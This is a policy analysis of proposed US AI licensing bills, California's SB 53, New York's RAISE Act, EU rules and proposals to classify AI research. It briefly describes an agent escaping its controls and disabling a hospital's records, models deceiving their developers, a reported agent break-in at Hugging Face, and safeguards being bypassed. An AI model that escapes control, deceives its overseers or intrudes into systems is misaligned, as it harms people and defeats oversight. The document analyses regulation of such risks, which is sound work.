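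Rasser would protect his agency with fixed terms for its leaders, funds that a hostile administration could not easily cut, and published assessments alongside the classified ones. Hassabis proposes a private standards body, funded by the AI companies and overseen by the government, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Most of its board would be independent technical experts. Unlike a federal agency, it could hire them at market salaries, but it would depend on the firms it judged. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft.

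Ball objects to any single licensing body because he thinks that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to understand, and that both the industry and its opponents would lobby it for favours. His objection is strong against a licence for AI in general, but weaker against one that covers only the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because the government already employs most of the experts on those risks.

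The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the duty to take part in it would remain. The two should expire together. Seven years is also a long time to keep a definition based on computing power. An expiry date would not have ended the atomic controls in 1949, but organised companies would lobby against renewing an AI law, so Congress might not renew it.

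The bill has no supersession clause. Congress could copy section 8 of the 1946 Act, but the clause should also name who decides whether the law and a treaty conflict, and say what happens if the treaty fails. An exception for allies is more urgent, since the worst diplomatic damage of 1946 came from cutting off Britain and Canada. Rasser wants the United States and its allies to recognise one another's reviews. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework adds common safety standards with allies and an emergency line to Beijing, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Neither proposal needs a treaty, but a law that classified every test result would make both difficult.

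### Constitutional limits

Courts have not settled whether requiring a licence to release a model restricts speech, so a careful drafter would assume that the First Amendment applies. The Supreme Court set the conditions for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a Baltimore exhibitor who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The censor must grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must bear the burden of proof. The court must then decide promptly. Anthropic's draft resembles this arrangement, and Rasser's comes close. The June letter met none of the conditions.

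The Court is more lenient when a permit has nothing to do with what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) it upheld a permit requirement for large gatherings in parks, and asked only for adequate standards and effective court review. The government would argue that a test of hacking ability concerns what software does rather than what it says. That argument would fail if the licence judged a model's opinions, as China's filing does. The November framework limits its examiners to national security and rules out "content moderation", which is sensible both legally and politically.

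When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935, and it rejected another challenge in 2025, so two newer doctrines matter more for a vague licensing law. To satisfy the major questions doctrine, the statute should use the word "licence" and say what needs one. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. A commerce secretary defending a reading of "imminent catastrophic risk" could therefore count on less deference than the AEC received in 1961, when it won the Detroit case partly because of its own consistent reading of the law.

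The Constitution also requires due process before the government takes property. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to give up wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have given Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply. An AI developer that was denied a licence could ask for the same.

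In an emergency, the government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if they found imminent danger, partly because the owner could get a quick hearing afterwards. That decision could support Rasser's 72-hour power if a hearing followed soon enough.

In the United States, a fixed term may not keep a president from dismissing an agency's director. The Supreme Court held in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president. Protected funding and written findings would therefore matter more to the agency's independence than the length of its director's term.

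### One model under six laws

Suppose that in 2027 an American company with $2 billion a year in AI revenue finishes a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The model finds serious software flaws faster than any model on sale. Its safeguards stop most attempts at misuse, and the company wants to sell access but keep the weights private.

| Law | Wait before release | Evidence | If officials object |
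|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No fixed period | Classified tests; code, data and weights on request | They report the risks; the company may still release |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | NSA's own access; the company's safety tests and plans | The company generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| Rasser's agency | 30 days | Tests that an independent party has checked | Anything from a repair with monitoring to conditions on release |
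| Anthropic's draft | No approval needed | The company's tests; reviews by registered evaluators | Commerce asks a judge to halt the model |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No approval needed | Assessments by licensed outside bodies | The commerce secretary suspends or restricts development |
| China's filing | Until officials accept the filing | Training data and sample answers, mostly checked for content | The service cannot launch |

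In this case the NSA would probably recommend a trial with selected defenders before general sale. The 60-day limit covers the review but not the repairs, so a demanding recommendation could delay the model much longer. Rasser's agency could reach the same result, but it would have to publish its reasons or put them in a classified finding that a court could read. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could go ahead at once. Commerce might be able to show that a billion dollars of damage was possible, since the 2017 NotPetya attack cost about ten billion by common estimates. It would have a much harder time showing that this model made such an attack foreseeable in the near term, and the judge would probably refuse its request.

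Chinese officials would spend most of their effort on the danger posed by the model's answers about politics. Under the filing rules, they might pay little attention to its skill at finding flaws.

Now suppose that two weeks after release, a rival's researchers find a way around the safeguards, as Amazon's did in June. Rasser's agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could order a repair and monitoring while customers kept using the model, and the order would lapse without a written finding. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill fits this case badly. As MeriTalk describes it, the NSA reviews a model before release and after substantial changes, so discovering a weakness would not trigger a review. But the repair might count as a substantial change, and the company would then have to wait for another review before installing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act only by claiming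 that catastrophe was imminent, which would encourage the secretary to exaggerate the danger or delay acting.

Rasser's design handles both events best, mainly because it includes remedies between approval and a shutdown. It also requires the most from an agency that does not exist. If a company planned to publish its model's weights, only the review before release would matter, and the government might reasonably insist on a longer one.

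### Prospects after the elections

All these American proposals are still bills, drafts or outlines, and any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. As of June 2026, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to committee the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The American AI Security Act is before two House committees. Lieu, since elected to the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

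Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original bill would have stopped them from adding their own duties. Lau and colleagues also report that Democrats disagree over whether a special committee should handle AI. Several incoming chairs oppose one because it would take work from their own committees. Congress had the same argument in 1945, which led to the creation of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

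More radical plans await the new Congress. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models, through charters that companies would have to renew every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a vote in Congress to get a charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Such a vote would make each charter a political contest. Her outline also does not define an AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders would suspend the development of advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he intends to reintroduce his bill in January.

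Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. A bill needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Four Republican senators could therefore send a licensing law to the president, but overriding a veto would take 11 of them and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance. He thinks majorities of both parties would probably support stronger export controls on China, and he expects little resistance to making companies protect their weights from theft. He is less sure of the support for shutdown switches and whistleblower protection. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also expects some help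 from Republicans who distrust the industry.

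## AI disclosure laws and proposals for AI secrecy

People risked prison under the atomic energy laws of 1946 for publishing what they knew, whereas companies mostly risk fines under the laws that now apply to frontier models for withholding information. Legislators reversed the rule largely because the American government held most of the knowledge about atomic energy in 1946, while officials in 2026 have to ask companies what their models can do.

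The older approach of government secrecy still has supporters. Some legal scholars think the Atomic Energy Act may already cover what an AI model writes about nuclear weapons, and others have studied how Congress could classify AI research.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

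A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control. The legislature let each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can fine a company that departs from its published framework. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

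Developers must also publish a report with each new model. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments, the results and outsiders' role in them, but they need not publish the tests themselves. About every three months, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. These summaries and companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

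SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. If a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff have only California's general whistleblower protections.

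New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature copied most of California's definitions. Large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The office can write regulations, including ones that require further reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

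In New York, a large developer must file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and it must renew the statement every two years. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the company has to identify itself but does not have to show that its model is safe.

Smaller companies that train frontier models must report incidents in both states, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois bill added the independent audits that New York left out.

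### Europe's duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later.

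The Act says little about how to do these things. The detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. European officials therefore see much more than the public does, while Californian officials see little beyond the public material except the summaries about internal use.

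| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each model | The same | Summary of training data; under the code, some safety summaries |
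| What goes only to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | Technical documents; incident reports; under the code, full safety reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | None in this Act | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
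| What companies may redact | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Under the code, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum fine would be $600 million. Such a company takes in more than $1 million every half hour, so in California the investigation and publicity probably deter it more than a $1 million fine does.

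### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer sells the same frontier model in California, New York and France. An agent running on the model escapes its controls while working for a customer and locks the records system of a hospital in Lyon. A patient dies because doctors cannot see the records. The developer's engineers discover their model's part in this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, while other patients are still in danger.

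Both state laws require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, by nine on Tuesday. In this case that would probably be a French authority. The company must report to New York's new office by nine on Thursday, giving the date, a short plain description, why the event qualifies and whether it was using the model internally. If it has signed the European code, its deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack to the AI Office is Saturday 6 March. It has until 16 March to report to the Californian office, although most of the leading American developers are based in that state.

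The company may amend its state reports if it learns more, but does not have to. Under the European code it must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

None of these three laws requires the company to tell the public about the incident. California and New York will publish yearly summaries without names, and the first to cover this incident would appear in January 2028. Readers might learn that a model contributed to a death, but not which company built it.

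Suppose the hospital restores its system before anybody is harmed. In California and New York, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The company would therefore have to report only if the damage met the definition of a catastrophe, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of one. Under these definitions, a company can avoid reporting a model that escapes its control and does modest damage, even though this is the kind of warning a regulator would most want.

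### The first test of enforcement

This gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. California officials concluded that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed the compromise that produced the law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have given companies 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own outside a user's request, if the event raised the risk of critical harm.

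OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He told a conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. A prosecutor with general powers can therefore pursue an incident that a disclosure law misses, but only after learning about it. Bonta learned of this one through OpenAI's public disclosure rather than through SB 53.

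Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the modest scope of SB 53. They argue that governments risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act too soon and leaving people exposed if they wait, so California began by collecting evidence for later rules. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and then checks what they report. This checking is weak because the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not let it inspect models or laboratories, whereas the AEC had inspection powers from the start. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs stronger means of evaluating models and more information about serious incidents.

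The same report shows how few people can do this work. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. Lord Cherwell made a similar point about British nuclear physicists in 1946.

### The federal effort to override the states

Congress has not overridden these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws that conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither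 the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

EPIC is largely right, since an executive order can tell federal lawyers to sue but cannot repeal a statute. Pressure from such suits may still lead states to weaken their laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The 2024 law covered different matters from SB 53.

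The technology industry's main argument is cost. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argued on 1 December that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, though it may hold for rules on chatbots or age checks.

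In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would write most of the state disclosure rules into federal law and, in exchange, bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many laws do not neatly separate development from use. A rule about what a chatbot may tell children, for instance, could force a company to change how it trains the model. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who has proposed his own disclosure law, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

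The draft's authors improved its disclosure provisions in July, when they introduced them as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Loss of control without injury | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model that deceives its developer | Not on the list | Reportable if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
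| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers, every six months, for large developers | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed verifiers, at least every six months, for the largest |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same |

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under either version of the federal proposal, so the proposal is stronger on incident reporting than the state laws it would have displaced. Trahan's later outline would keep this reporting requirement while leaving stricter state laws in force.

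The California Legislature had already prepared for a federal law. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal incident rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a company that follows them then complies with the state's rules. This works much like the supersession clause of 1946, except that the new rule must meet that standard and the state decides whether it does. The legislature also barred cities from regulating catastrophic risks from frontier developers, so a California city could not do what Cambridge did with recombinant DNA.

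### Whether an AI model can hold restricted data

In 1946 Congress defined restricted data by subject and made no exception for machines. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating restricted data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. The government used this theory against *The Progressive* in 1979. Federal officials who suspected a model of disclosing restricted data could subpoena its developer to examine its answers.

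How secrecy law applies to a model may depend on how the company releases it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers are secret. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove such filters. If someone can extract nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights might be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment training put the information there, and publishing them might be a crime.

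A prosecutor would still have to prove bad intent or reason to foresee the harm, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies' own warnings could help prove it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer to models that posed real nuclear and biological risks. A general warning about future models is weak evidence that a developer knew what a particular answer would contain, but a court that followed the judge in the *Progressive* case might accept it.

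Disclosure laws and secrecy laws could work against each other. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could give expert help with a nuclear weapon, and every honest assessment would add to the evidence of what the company had reason to believe. Testing is also awkward because an evaluator without a security clearance cannot lawfully learn from the government which of the model's answers are right.

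The risk of prosecution is small in practice, because the Department of Energy would have to find a model's answer and the Secretary or deputy would have to declare it restricted data. An order to withdraw a model is more plausible, though it would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for smaller developers, who lack the large companies' private contacts with officials. They also question whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct the secrets. Control of plutonium and enriched uranium would then matter more, as it did in the 1940s.

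They also warn that the Atomic Energy Act may bar states from regulating nuclear information. They were writing about SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for disasters. SB 53 is less exposed to preemption, because it requires companies to describe their precautions and lets them redact whatever federal law forbids them to publish.

### Proposals to classify AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether Congress should let certain agencies classify some AI research, including work done outside government. Mark and Scher call this sound policy, without arguing that it should come before other measures, and consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent. They compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. A better algorithm lets a developer train the same model with fewer chips, so publishing it can undo part of what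 chip export controls achieve. Classification would also keep dangerous methods from terrorists and commercial knowledge from rival states.

Advocates of AI secrecy have one good historical example. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Their programme might have gone very differently if they had read the American result.

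However, the physicists withheld that paper voluntarily, knew exactly which result mattered, and were lucky that the Germans made a mistake. The case supports withholding a particular finding when researchers understand its danger, but it is poor support for classifying a whole field, where most results are not that important.

Mark and Scher themselves raise the serious constitutional objection that a ban on publishing research is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It persuaded one judge of this in a case about the hydrogen bomb, but a paper on cheaper training is many steps from any harm. Academic work would have the strongest protection, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. Mark and Scher think that requiring a licence to release models would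 fare better in court, partly because they doubt that the First Amendment protects model weights.

Researchers would also have practical objections. Congress could name three nuclear subjects to keep secret in 1946, but AI subjects are harder to separate, because the same improvement to an algorithm may help a model translate, prove theorems and break into computers. Secrecy would keep safety researchers outside the companies from finding mistakes in methods that everybody relies on. Leading developers already treat their best methods as trade secrets, so classification would mainly restrict universities and employees who wanted to change jobs, while Chinese developers remained free to publish.

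A narrower scheme could follow the rule the AEC later adopted for isotope separation, which kept research open until it showed a reasonable potential for dangerous use. Officials would still need to define that threshold for algorithms, and nobody has yet done so convincingly.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Companies already decide what AI research information to withhold without a secrecy law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got access to Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative,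 saying that it could accelerate other developers.

Ziosi and colleagues name AI that automates its own development among the problems California is not yet ready for. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration of AI development, so the public learned from the outside assessment something the company had not disclosed. But other researchers cannot check METR's estimate without the evidence behind it.

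Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the evidence showed which uses of AI speed up research most, competitors could copy them, and a faster race might be more dangerous for everybody. Mark and Scher argue for classification on much the same grounds. But Anthropic would also want to hide this evidence for purely commercial reasons, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the redaction served the public. A company hiding an embarrassing finding could give the same explanation.

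SB 53 requires companies that redact documents to describe what they remove, justify it and keep the full text for five years. These rules cover only documents the law requires, so they would not have applied to METR's assessment, which was voluntary. Even for required documents, the company decides what it needs to remove and does not have to show the state the original.

### Who should decide what is withheld

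On paper, the American and British atomic laws treated secrecy differently. The American law kept all information on its three subjects secret until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. The British law covered only atomic plant, and required the Minister to release information he judged unimportant for defence. The British rule was better for science because scientists could publish theory without permission.

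In both countries, though, the default in doubtful cases was secrecy, and the government, which held most of the secrets, made the decision. SB 53 requires companies to publish information but lets each company decide doubtful cases about its own redactions, so the party with the most to hide again makes the decision.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of whatever they publish in redacted form. The largest developers' licensed verifiers would send each assessment to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. Under such rules, an official could have read the evidence that Anthropic kept from its rivals. Elsewhere, the bill gives the department only the redacted version of the yearly audits, an inconsistency that needs to be fixed.

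Giving officials the evidence does not guarantee that they will use it well. The Commerce Department is part of an administration that keeps its framework for reviewing models secret. De Mooy notes that the administration reportedly told the department's AI testing centre in June to stop publishing its assessments. If the department alone held the full reports, secrecy might move from the companies to the government, as the scientists of 1945 feared. Obernolte and Trahan's bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general receive the incident reports and the summaries about internal use, but it does not clearly entitle them to the unredacted assessments.

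The American presumption of secrecy from 1946 is still defensible for instructions on building a weapon, because the harm is grave and readers gain little. But the presumption should favour publication for evidence about how companies manage risk. A company should have to justify each redaction to an official who has read the unredacted text, and a judge should settle disputes quickly. The evaluator should be free to say whether the missing evidence supports the published conclusion.

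Redactions that exist only to avoid helping competitors should expire. Neither atomic law set a release date, and officials kept some reactor data secret for years after other countries had worked it out. The best downloadable models are only about three months behind the leaders, so Anthropic's evidence from October 2026 will probably be of little use to a rival by the end of 2027, but it would still help researchers judge whether METR was right.
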